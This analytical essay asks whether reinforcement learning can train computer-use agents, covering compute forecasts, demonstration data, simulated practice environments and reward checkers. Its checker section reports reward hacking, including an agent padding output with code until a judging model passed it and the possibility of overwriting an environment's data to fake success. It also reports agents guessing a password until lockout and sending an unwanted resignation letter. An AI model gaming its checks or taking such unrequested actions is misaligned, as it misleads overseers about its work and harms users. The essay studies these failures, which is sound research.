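Douglas explains well why AlphaZero was a poor base for office work and why a language model is a better one, but his explanation covers only the easiest tasks. AlphaZero played against copies of itself, so its opponent got stronger as it improved. Office software doesn't supply harder tasks as an agent improves. An agent that reliably fills in cells may still fail every attempt at a two-hour expense claim, and then someone has to build tasks of intermediate difficulty. A weaker form of Erdil's worry therefore remains, that the recipe could start well on easy computer tasks and then stall on harder ones.

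### Counting the breakthroughs

Besiroglu also tried to estimate how many large abilities the field can still afford. Over the previous ten years, the computation used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that time AI acquired roughly three big abilities, namely complex games, language, and abstract reasoning with mathematics and code. That makes one for every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thought three or four more orders were possible before data centres, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate,

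$$\frac{3 \text{ to } 4 \text{ orders of magnitude left}}{3 \text{ per ability}} \approx 1.0 \text{ to } 1.3 \text{ more abilities}$$

If AI needs to stay coherent over long tasks, act as an agent and have full multimodal understanding to do remote work, and each of these takes a separate breakthrough, then getting there will require nine orders of magnitude more compute, which the world can't supply soon.

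In the March podcast, Barnett had used almost the same list to argue for optimism. AI had solved three domains in ten years, so if three or four remained, they should take another ten to fifteen. Erdil answered that those ten years had taken nine orders of magnitude of scaling, a pace that could not last. Barnett then asked how Erdil could be confident that AI would not solve two or three remaining domains during the current scale-up. Erdil expected AI to solve one more before 2030, as big as mathematics, but guessed that it would be something like long context or multimodality, not agency. Erdil thought agency would probably need a new paradigm, discovered along the way as reasoning had been. Erdil also suspected the list was too short, because somebody in 2010 could have said that only one or two things were left, and people notice new obstacles each time AI clears one.

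The estimate depends on a list of past abilities, and nobody gave a rule for what belongs on it. Someone who counted image recognition, speech and translation separately would list six, and the same arithmetic would then give two more abilities instead of Besiroglu's one. The spacing between abilities is just as uncertain. On Besiroglu's figures, computation grew about tenfold a year, so o1 came about four orders of magnitude of computation after language if GPT-3 (2020) unlocked language, and about one and a half if GPT-4 did.

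Another problem with Besiroglu's use of total computation to measure what an ability requires is that RL, which produced reasoning, can grow much faster than the total. If RL took 1% of a model's training computation, a developer could multiply it by 100 and only roughly double the total. Douglas made this point less formally, saying that 2025 would be exciting because developers could increase RL so dramatically.

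Douglas did accept the broader worry about limits that Patel raised. He said that computation will grow fast over the next few years and that progress will become less likely per year after that. The two sides agree that this period of fast growth is limited but disagree about whether models will achieve agency during it.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to argue against the analogy with reasoning. They point out that machines have been doing things that look like reasoning since the 1950s, including chess, formal logic and the multiplication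 of very large numbers. If reasoning was always going to come early, they argue, then how quickly it came is weak evidence about agency.

Erdil (2024) explains the mechanism in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Evolution has had a long time to improve the brain's methods for old abilities that are valuable for survival and reproduction, so engineers struggle to match them. Mathematics is too recent for evolution to have done the same, so people are bad at it in absolute terms and a machine can overtake them quickly.

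Erdil proposes a rough test of how hard an ability is to build, based on how much people with the same amount of practice differ in it. In the March podcast, Erdil gave chess as an example of an ability that varies widely. Taking chess programs from ordinary club player to world champion required about 100,000 times as much computation. No function that evolution had really optimised would vary so much between people. Nobody's body, for example, is 100,000 times as energy-efficient as a neighbour's. Nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and adjust it when something changes, so by this test that ability should be hard to build.

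Patel replied that a lion can't book a flight or do remote work. Patel argued that people differ from animals because they can form a long plan and carry it out in surroundings they have never seen. That ability is recent, so by the logic of Moravec's paradox, AI should get it soon. Erdil thought that animals already pursue long-term goals and have much of what a worker needs, and that people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them far better material to learn from. Neither of them had a way to measure how old planning is, and the paradox implies that AI will learn it early if it is recent but late if it is old.

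Its application to computer use is even less clear, because the verdict depends on which part of the work one considers. Erdil's 2024 essay puts software engineering and substantial parts of remote management among the jobs that AI should automate earlier, and car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons among the later ones. Computer use looks more like the first group. Humans did not evolve to fill in web forms, and a model that outputs "click at (210, 237)" needs no dexterity. But it does need vision, which evolved long ago, and perhaps the ability to keep track of a goal through interruptions.

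Yu Su's *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025) makes the comparison directly, but its best arguments have little to do with evolution. Su, who studies computer-use agents at Ohio State University, points out that mathematics and code are formal systems, while every website has its own rules. The same thing is called an Issue in GitHub, a Ticket in Jira and a Card in Trello. Some shops require a login before payment, and others take the payment first. The screen shows only part of the underlying program, so the agent has to infer the rest. Much of what people know about their work is also unwritten, such as which brands to buy or who has to approve a purchase. Su's extreme example is Amazon's cloud services, for which professionals typically need months of training to get certified.

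That is a good reason to expect trouble for agents, but it isn't an example of Moravec's paradox, because people find Amazon's cloud services hard too. The difficulties Su describes are mostly about information the model lacks. An agent can sometimes get that information by looking around or asking, so this is a different problem from matching vision that evolved over half a billion years.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find both groups boring and leave them out, so the tasks that remain make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer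 vision was once a standard example of a problem that stayed hard for deep reasons, but it became tractable around 2012 through ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

I think Narayanan's objection is strong enough that we should give the paradox little weight as a forecast. One version is more useful because people can check it. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, notes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research an agent does. Erdil expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on agentic, multimodal and long tasks. An agent could then be capable of doing a job but too slow or expensive to be worth using.

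Narayanan doesn't side with the optimists either. The essay suggests that AI reasons well in closed domains with fixed rules, and that progress in law, for example, may be slow because nothing can grade millions of arguments quickly and accurately. On this view, the question is about feedback rather than evolution, as it was for Douglas the year before.

### Only a harder feedback loop?

Patel asked Douglas why computer use should be months away rather than decades. In 2007, researchers at Google trained a simple language model on two trillion tokens. In hindsight it looks like a precursor of today's systems, but the field still needed years of new techniques to get to them. The clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 might be at the same stage.

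Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering. A model can take in anything that a developer can turn into tokens, including screenshots. Models could already see, draw boxes around objects in an image and reason about difficult concepts. The only difference, Douglas told Patel, was that computer use is "slightly harder to pose into these feedback loops" than mathematics and coding.

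The rest of Douglas's explanation was about effort. He described laboratories as short of people and time, so they worked on whatever seemed most valuable and tractable, which was coding. He said researchers also liked problems that matched their own idea of intelligence, and respected a model for beating them at the AIME but not for beating them at building an Excel model.

The diagnosis has held up better than the word "slightly". In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel was still asking why computer use had progressed so much more slowly than coding. Difficulty checking success can't be the reason, because it is easy to see whether the right item was ordered. Patel answered that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. A developer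 can set this up for a coding problem by copying the files, but Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Andrej Karpathy had made a similar distinction in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), where he said a practice environment needs to be resettable and efficient as well as rewardable.

This is still a difference in feedback loops, so Douglas named the right obstacle. But removing that obstacle requires building copies of Slack, Gmail and many other programs, which Patel called labour-intensive. Patel expected rapid progress once models could build faithful copies themselves, and wrote that computer use "may soon be solved".

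The part about effort is harder to assess. Patel asked Douglas whether an agent could do a person's taxes, including going through receipts and deciding which purchases were business expenses. "If someone at one of the labs cares about it," Douglas said. Patel objected that this was not a real prediction, and as it stands the objection is right. If success is the only evidence of enough effort, no failure can count against the claim that enough effort will succeed.

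Douglas said it would be extremely surprising if agents were not even reasonably robust by May 2026, and that this would suggest "something strangely difficult" about computer use in particular. Douglas allowed another possible explanation, an "escape patch". If coding had advanced much faster while computer use still performed badly, perhaps everyone had concentrated on coding. But Douglas thought this unlikely, because computer use was valuable enough for people to care about.

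That last remark makes the claim testable, because outsiders can judge effort without looking at results. They can check whether laboratories sell computer-use products, hire people to work on them and pay for practice environments. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all offered computer use, and specialist companies were selling practice environments. Neglect is therefore a much less plausible explanation for a bad result now than it was in May 2025, though it may still explain failure on an obscure program that no laboratory has worked on.

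Even where the excuse holds, it weakens the comparison with reasoning. Douglas said that one person-month of work would solve the tax problem. If there were 10,000 kinds of office task and each needed its own person-month, the total would be about 830 person-years. A large company could afford that, but reasoning arrived in nothing like this way, and the work would leave out every task that nobody had thought to include. Patel immediately drew the same conclusion, saying that Douglas seemed to expect no agent that could generalise beyond its training.

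Douglas did expect generalisation, but later and from more RL. Developers once had to train small models like GPT-2 separately for each job. Then GPT-4, trained on enough varied material, did better than the specialised models at all of those jobs. Douglas thought RL was repeating this history. An early sign was an agent at Anthropic that was good at investigating the inner workings of other models, though it had not been trained by RL for that job. But the job relies heavily on programming and reasoning in text, the skills RL had already trained most, so the agent's success is weaker evidence that an agent could use unfamiliar software on a screen.

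## Do models trained mostly on text know enough to start from?

R1-Zero could learn from its own attempts because its base model already solved about one contest problem in six. That base model had learned from a vast amount of written mathematics. The web has far less material showing people working at a computer, because people who publish a spreadsheet almost never publish a record of the clicks that produced it.

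In the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel illustrated this objection with a comparison from Mechanize. Someone trying to train GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980 would have nowhere near enough data, even with enough chips. Mechanize argued that the internet's free data had been enough for language but not for reliable agents. Patel thought computer use was about where language had been with GPT-2, and that models had hardly practised its basic actions. Patel allowed that text might already give them a good prior, but had seen no public evidence that they needed less data than before.

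A model learning Excel in 2025 can learn from sources such as manuals, forum answers and the code of millions of web pages. The comparison with 1980 assumes that nothing can replace the missing recordings. Researchers tried to train computer-use agents before they had language models to build on, and those attempts give us some evidence of how much these other sources help.

### Before there were language models

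*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform where agents did web tasks with raw key presses and mouse movements. Crowdworkers wrote questions that a website could answer and recorded themselves finding the answers. The researchers stored the web traffic so that agents would see the same pages on every attempt. They then trained agents by imitation and by RL.

The agents learned to complete a range of the tasks, but the paper's closing assessment was that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

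A year later, Liu, Guu and colleagues explained in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) why RL had such trouble here. When an agent books a flight or answers an email, one mistake can ruin the whole sequence, so the agent rarely earns a reward and learning stalls. They used human demonstrations to narrow down which actions the agent tried.

Karpathy worked on web agents at OpenAI. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the project came so early that they shouldn't have been working on it. "You have to get the language model first," he said.

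The field eventually adopted this view. Sager and colleagues reviewed 87 agents and found a shift after ChatGPT from specialised agents trained by RL to agents built on large pretrained models. OpenAI also returned to its old project. A member of its ChatGPT agent team told an interviewer that the computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2".

This is only a rough experiment, since the networks of 2017 were also smaller and the algorithms older. A language model also wasn't the only way to solve the problem. In 2022 researchers matched average human performance on a later collection of small web tasks by combining imitation with RL. They found that earlier work had mainly lacked human recordings, and they used up to 400 times as many. So a prior for computer use can come from text or from watching people, and the early agents had too little of either.

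### What the text leaves out

Pretraining on text teaches a model what a pivot table is for, that Ctrl+Shift+T reopens a closed browser tab, and how a web form's code relates to the boxes on the page. Pretraining on images teaches it to read screenshots.

An online guide may include the instruction to click Save, but not the button's position on the screen, such as (1740, 62). Turning an instruction into an exact place on the screen is called *grounding*, and ordinary text gives a model almost no practice at it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of Alibaba's open models that take in both text and images. The version with 7 billion parameters found the right spot 88.8% of the time on a test with ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, but only 27.6% of the time on high-resolution screens from professional software, where the targets are small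 and crowded. These models had probably had some practice with screens before their release, so a model with none might do worse.

The other gap was in habits such as checking whether a click worked, going back after a mistake and stopping when the work is done. Wang and colleagues measured some of this with a test that compares each of a model's actions with those a person might reasonably take at that step. The largest Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, chose an acceptable action 67% of the time. It recognised that a task was finished in only about half of cases, and the 7-billion version did so in 3%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which was trained to use computers, did so in 80%.

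Yet the same 72-billion model completed only 5.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld test of short desktop tasks. The two results fit together. The step-by-step test puts the model back on the right path after every error, while a real desktop does not. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and each has a 67% chance, the model succeeds with probability

$$0.67^{10} \approx 0.02$$

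So the starting models knew roughly what to do at most steps and still failed nearly every task.

An average success rate of 5% may not have been enough to begin RL. The model could probably do a few easy tasks fairly often and the rest almost never, and it would have learned little from RL on the rest.

### Forty thousand recordings

Wang and colleagues tried to fill these gaps with human demonstrations. They gave annotators a program that ran in the background on the annotators' own computers and recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. They released 22,625 recorded tasks, which cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites and take 18.6 steps on average.

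A raw recording is a poor training example. One task can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements, so the researchers merged the recorded input into clicks, drags and typed strings. They then paired each action with a picture of the screen before it. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that picture could learn to click wherever it sees the pointer. To avoid this, they used the last distinct picture from before the mouse began to move.

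A model trained directly on about 27,000 of these demonstrations completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The recordings showed what people did but not why. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the screens before and after each action, mark the mistaken steps so that training would skip them, and write out reasoning that could have led to each good step. With this added reasoning and some other changes to the training, the score on a similar amount of data rose to 18.5%. Patel had said that a model only needs to plug what it knows into its actions, and for these models written reasoning seems to have provided much of that connection.

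The final versions also trained on extra practice at grounding and on general text and images. Three results help to separate clicking from acting:

| Model | Right spot, Ubuntu screens | Right spot, ordinary screens | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B before this training | 46.5% | 87.0% | 3.9% |
| OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B | 45.7% | 88.5% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 59.6% | 93.4% | 34.8% |

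The first two models are about equally good at finding things on a screen, but the second completes six times as many tasks, although it is much smaller. It must have learned something from the demonstrations and the reasoning about how to carry a task through.

The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, improved from 5.0% to 45.0% through imitation alone. It beat OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which was trained with RL as well as imitation and scored 31.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than both, at 61.4%.

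These models also gave RL much more to learn from. One of the 7-billion-parameter versions completed 18.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 39.2% in at least one of 16 attempts. It can't have completed more than 18.4% of tasks on every attempt, so at least a fifth of all tasks must have produced both successes and failures.

However, as with the thousand worked examples that taught models to reason, the training data came partly from stronger models that already existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the reasoning, could itself use a computer, and OpenCUA-72B also trained on 8,000 attempts by an agent built around OpenAI's o3. Some of the skill in these open models therefore came from companies that have not published how they produced it.

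### Learning from other people's screens

Annotators are expensive, while YouTube has many videos of people demonstrating software. Those videos don't come with a record of which keys and buttons the person pressed. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover that record. They trained one model to detect when an action happens in a video and another to infer details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. Researchers call this inverse dynamics because it infers the action from its effect. The first model was trained on 154 hours of recordings with known actions.

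Lu and colleagues applied the method to 39,000 tutorial videos and extracted 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens. They used GPT-5 to add a short explanation for each step, based partly on what the presenter was saying. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this material, followed by 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations.

| Training | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
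| Demonstrations only | 9.3% |
| Half the video data, then demonstrations | 13.3% |
| All the video data, then demonstrations | 15.8% |

The videos clearly helped, although the second half added less than the first. They don't seem necessary, though, because OpenCUA-7B started from the same model and reached 28.1% without using actions inferred from video on this scale. It was allowed no more steps per task, but it was trained on a much larger mixture of demonstrations, grounding practice and general data.

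One reason may be that many of the labels are wrong. When people checked 500 inferred actions, about two-thirds were right. On a separate test, the system detected only 8% of single key presses, since pressing a key often changes little on the screen. Video may therefore be a poor source for learning keyboard shortcuts in particular.

In 2026, Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, relied far more heavily on video. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* presents the company's FDM-1, which learns to predict a person's next key press or mouse movement from the preceding video. Contractors supplied 40,000 hours of recordings with known actions. The company used these to train a model that labels actions in video, applied it to a collection of 11 million hours of screen video, and trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video. FDM-1 did not start from a language model,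 though some of its training data included transcripts of speech.

The size of that collection changes the objection about missing data, because the recordings existed but were unlabeled and too expensive to process. The company says existing models use a million tokens for each minute of full-speed video, while its own method fits an hour and 40 minutes into the same number. At those rates, 11 million hours would take about 660 trillion tokens with the old method and 6.6 trillion with the new one. DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly text. Video and text tokens don't carry the same information, but a large developer could at least process the smaller number.

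Standard Intelligence argues that a general computer agent needs internet-scale video, just as GPT-3 needed internet-scale text. If so, Mechanize was right about what was missing. The published results for FDM-1 do not yet establish this. The company released demonstrations, such as making a gear in the 3D program Blender, and results on its own tests of typing, memory, pointing and design work. It gave no score on OSWorld or a similar public test, so it is unknown whether FDM-1 would beat a language model trained on a few thousand demonstrations at an office task. On the company's tests, training on inferred actions produced better mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but typing and verbal skills improved more slowly, which is consistent with the trouble Lu and colleagues had with keys.

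The company also has a stake in the answer. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* announces $75 million to train larger models of this kind and lists Karpathy among the company's investors and advisers. His involvement is a little surprising, because he thinks the language model has to come first. But FDM-1 learns from millions of hours of human behaviour before any training with rewards, so it doesn't repeat the mistake of 2017.

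### A small supplement or a second pretraining?

Reasoning began with a model that nearly had the ability. Computer use began in much the same way if a small amount of demonstration data was enough. If it took a large new corpus, computer use needed its own pretraining, and the comparison with reasoning is misleading.

The open experiments are closer to the first reading. OpenCUA-72B trained on about 266 billion tokens after its starting model was complete. For scale, that is a little under 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek, a different model. Much of the 266 billion was general text and images, so the recordings made up a smaller share, not far from Patel's 1%.

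Computer use seems to take more human effort to teach than reasoning. R1-Zero learned to reason with no worked examples, and other models improved a great deal with a thousand. OpenCUA-32B was trained on about 40,000 recordings of people using computers and still failed two tasks in three. When Wang and colleagues increased their Windows and Mac demonstrations from 3,000 to 14,000, average performance on three tests more than doubled. If the demonstrations had only drawn out abilities the model already had, performance should have levelled off sooner.

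None of this proves that demonstrations were necessary, because neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tried RL on the starting model without them. That experiment would be the nearest equivalent of R1-Zero.

The leading developers have said little about their own training. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers its first computer-use product, the model learned to read screens and click accurately by imitating specialised data, then learned higher-level skills through RL. It combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through RL. OpenAI therefore did not rely on text pretraining and RL alone. But whether text gave the model enough to start from depends heavily on whether the "specialised data" meant a thousand hours of recordings or a million, and none of the leading laboratories seems to have published such a figure. Wang and colleagues complained in 2025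 that the training data behind the best systems remained closed.

The data companies are willing to collect offers a clue about what their models lack. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would record its employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train its models. According to an internal memo, the models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson said that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Recording keystrokes directly would capture input that video doesn't show. Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, 2026). According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors to upload real files from their past and current jobs.

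Meta probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble to collect this data if it thought pretraining on text already covered the basics. But it may have wanted the data to make a working agent more reliable, so the collection doesn't show that an agent can't get started without it. For short tasks, the evidence suggests that models trained mostly on text know enough to start from, and that a modest amount of extra data can mostly fill the gaps in their perception and habits.

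But almost none of this material covers long tasks. The demonstrations average 18.6 steps and the tutorial videos 39, while a task on *OSWorld 2.0* can take hundreds. Lu and colleagues found that raising the step limit from 20 to 50 improved their video-trained model by 1.65 percentage points, or about six tasks, but did not help the model trained only on demonstrations. They attribute the gain to the videos' longer examples.

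## Can work on a computer be turned into a training signal?

A finished expense claim is harder to grade than the contest answers DeepSeek's program marked by comparing one number with another. The agent will have edited some files and may have sent an email, so RL needs a program that checks whether those were the right changes. It also needs a way to undo the changes after each attempt, because sixteen attempts at one task must all start from the same state.

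### Building a place to practise

A half-trained agent can't safely practise on the open web. It clicks at random, deletes data and may buy something for $5,000, according to Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*. Websites also change overnight, so clicks that were correct one day can be wrong the next. Developers therefore build copies of websites for agents to practise on.

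Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, explain how they made 32,112 practice tasks this way. Several of them had also worked on OpenCUA, the project that collected human demonstrations. Each task has four parts:

1. An application. For desktop work this is a real program, such as the spreadsheet LibreOffice Calc, running in a virtual machine. For web work it is an imitation of a site such as Slack or Gmail, typically about 6,000 lines of code, with similar menus but no login and no connection to the outside world.
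2. A starting state. A script fills the application with data, so the same imitation mail program can open with an empty inbox or with a large backlog.
3. An instruction in ordinary language.
4. A checker, which inspects the final state and returns a score between 0 and 1.

One of their spreadsheets lists the employee numbers 42, 7, 1356, 890 and 15. The agent has to pad each number to five digits with a formula that uses the TEXT function. The checker gives 0.4 if the first cell holds a TEXT formula with the format "00000", 0.3 if the other four cells do too, and 0.3 if every formula refers to the number beside it. On the imitation websites, the checker gets a list of differences between the starting data and the current data from the site, so it doesn't need to inspect the screen. The list shows, for example, that a channel is now called "engineering".

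Using a copy of the site avoids the problem Patel raised, that Amazon would block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Each attempt has its own session, so many agents can use one copy without seeing each other's changes, and one command resets it.

AI agents did most of the building. One wrote the starting state and a solved version of it. Another wrote the checker from the instruction, without seeing the first agent's scripts, because an agent that writes both tends to produce a checker that repeats its own construction steps. The pipeline accepted a task only if the checker gave the starting state 0 and the solved version 1. A panel of models then rejected about 3,100 tasks for faults in the instruction or the checker. The pipeline removed another 1,278 that proved impossible or trivial when Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted them.

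The 10,858 tasks that Wang and colleagues used for RL would have cost between $2 million and $22 million at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for a practice task. Patel expected fast progress once models could build the copies of software themselves, and they can already build rough ones. But these copies are much simpler than the $300,000 replica of Slack that one interviewee described. They leave out logins, slow networks, limits on repeated requests and rare server failures.

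An agent can't learn to handle problems that never come up while it practices. In *From RL to IRL*, a talk about training agents at Amazon AGI Lab, Mishra (2026) showed an agent's early attempt to submit an expense. The agent entered the right amount, but its session had expired and a login screen appeared. It guessed at the password until the account locked. In another attempt, it clicked a Submit button inside an advertisement and began filling in personal details on a different website. Mishra's remedy is to add expired sessions, pop-ups and slow pages to the practice environment, so that the agent can learn to recover or hand control back to the user.

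### When the checker is wrong

A checker can reward work that the agent has not done or reject work that it has done, and fixing one error often causes the other. In the earlier employee-number example, the formula `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))` follows the instruction and displays the right result, but a checker that searches for the literal text "00000" would reject it. If the developer loosens the checker to look only at the displayed values, an agent can type 00042 by hand and still pass.

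Checkers that inspect only the final state also miss what happened along the way. Wang and colleagues concede that theirs can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. Mishra gives the example of an agent that completes an expense report but also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter. A checker that gives 0 to the untouched machine and 1 to the solved one may still misjudge the thousands of half-finished and damaged states in between.

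The harm a reward error does depends largely on whether the agent can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes experiments in which random errors lowered the final score but did not derail training. In another experiment, the model being trained found a weakness in the model that judged its answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly rewarded answers were empty. RL makes any behavior that earns reward more common, so an agent can hit a loophole by accident and then learn to exploit it, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

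In RL experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent also learned to exploit its verifier, which used a language model for part of its check. On some search tasks, the agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code into its output until the judging model wrongly passed it. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

Computer use gives the agent another way to cheat, because it acts on the same machine from which the checker takes its evidence. The imitation websites in *CUA-Gym* accept commands that overwrite their data, so an agent with a terminal could in principle write the solved state directly. Wang and colleagues saw reward and test scores rise together, which successful cheating would not produce. But *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model able to alter its own verifier may fail to cheat at first, give up, and succeed later, most readily when honest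 reward is scarce, as it usually is on long tasks.

### What an attempt costs

How does a long computer task compare with a mathematics problem as practice material? Suppose the mathematics attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and the computer task takes 300 steps with a screenshot at each. The other assumptions are these:

- A screenshot takes 1,000 tokens. The models in *CUA-Gym* use about one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 977 for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000.
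- The model writes 100 tokens per step, enough for a sentence and a click.
- It writes 30 tokens a second, about the speed in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a computer-use model from ByteDance.
- Each step takes 5 seconds, including the wait for the screen to settle. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), attempts of up to 60 steps took an average of 5 minutes.

The long task then uses

$$300 \times (1{,}000 + 100) = 330{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

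| | Mathematics problem | 300-step computer task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens of screenshots it reads | 0 | 300,000 |
| Time for one attempt | 5.6 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Rewards received | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards per million tokens | 100 | 3 |
| Rewards per hour of waiting | 10.8 | 2.4 |

So the computer task yields about 1/33 as much reward information per token. The difference in chip time is probably smaller, because a chip can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. Long reasoning before each click would make the difference larger. Wang and colleagues allow about 200,000 tokens for 100 turns, which at the same rate would be 600,000 tokens for 300 turns.

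These figures also assume that the model processes each screenshot only once. If it reread the whole history at every step, the total would be about 50 million tokens. Developers avoid this by storing the results of earlier processing and replacing old screenshots with a short placeholder.

Waiting for attempts to finish is a separate problem. R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training. At 25 minutes each, that many rounds would take 180 days if run one after another. Training systems therefore update the model with whichever attempts have finished and let the slow ones continue in the background. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that adding more graphics chips is rarely enough, since they would sit idle while screens load.

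Running many virtual machines at once takes fairly little hardware. Each one in *CUA-Universe* needs about four processor cores and no graphics chip, so an ordinary server can run 32 at once and complete 10,000 five-minute attempts in a little over a day. Attempts of 25 minutes would take about five and a half days. Reusing environments that were already running tripled the number of OSWorld attempts per second in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026). *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) measured 13.6 minutes per attempt on real applications and 6.1 on synthetic ones, and estimated that 12,000 attempts on real applications would cost an extra $28,000 in device rental and model judging.

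For short tasks, the total can be modest. A full run on the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models used 2,000 virtual machines and 512 graphics chips for about five days, or 61,440 GPU-hours. With 2,048 attempts per step for 1,000 steps, each attempt took roughly 108 seconds of chip time. The same calculation for R1-Zero gives 68 seconds. The comparison is loose because the chips and models differ, but RL on short computer tasks evidently doesn't take thirty times as much computing as RL on mathematics. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the chips would have cost about $123,000, far less than it would have cost to pay people to build the tasks by hand.

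During training, Wang and colleagues' smaller model also began to issue several actions at once, for example opening a menu, choosing Export and choosing PDF without waiting for a new screenshot each time. This shortened its attempts by 33–45% without hurting performance. The training did not reward speed directly, but attempts that ran out of steps failed.

### Which of the 300 steps mattered?

If an agent copies the wrong amount from a receipt at step 12 of an expense claim and does everything else correctly, the checker still gives it 0. RL then makes all 300 actions less likely, including the 299 good ones. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. It evens out over enough attempts, because the bad action turns up more often in failures than in successes, but that may take a very large number of attempts, and each one takes 25 minutes. Mathematics has the same problem, since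 every token of an answer shares the same reward, but DeepSeek could run millions of attempts.

Amazon AGI Lab warns that training an agent to make every action in a failed attempt less likely can destroy useful skills, such as the navigation it got right before its mistake. Long failures do more damage because they contain more tokens, so the lab suggests weighting training by attempt instead of by token.

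Partial credit is the simplest remedy. Suppose a task has ten milestones in a fixed order and the agent passes each one 70% of the time. It completes the task with probability

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

and a group of 16 attempts includes at least one success only 37% of the time. In the remaining groups, a single reward at the end treats an agent that failed at the first milestone and one that failed at the ninth as equally bad. If each milestone earns something, almost every group contains better and worse attempts to compare. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes the same complaint about OSWorld's scoring. It offers an alternative for testing agents, with more than 67,000 human judgements of individual steps across some 2,800 subgoals. That much human labour for about 300 tasks suggests why developers would like a model to do the judging.

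*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to get a training signal from individual steps. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 256 web tasks, taking at most 20 steps on each, and a program saved what the agent saw at each step. The agent then proposed several actions for each saved screen. A judging model scored each action 1 or 0 based on the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the target of the proposed click marked on it. RL then trained the agent to favour actions that scored 1. The agent did not carry out the proposed actions, so this stage needed no browser.

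They compared this with two simpler methods. The first trained the agent to imitate its own successful attempts. The second used RL but rewarded an action only if it matched what the agent had done at that step of a successful attempt, which penalises any other route to the same goal.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | WebVoyager tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 29.7% |
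| RL with rewards for matching actions | 34.7% |
| RL with a judging model | 42.4% |

When He and colleagues gave the judging model only steps from successful attempts, the score was just under 37%. So about two points of the improvement over matching came from better judgements, and most of the other five or six probably came from also learning from failed attempts. A judge with 4 billion parameters worked about as well as GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, so a mediocre judge seems to be good enough for choosing between possible clicks.

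The judge may not be good enough for long tasks. It has to predict what a click would do because it isn't shown the next screen. It may also approve twenty steps that each look sensible but together make no progress on the task. On Online-Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with the judge (28.8%) than with matching rewards (29.9%).

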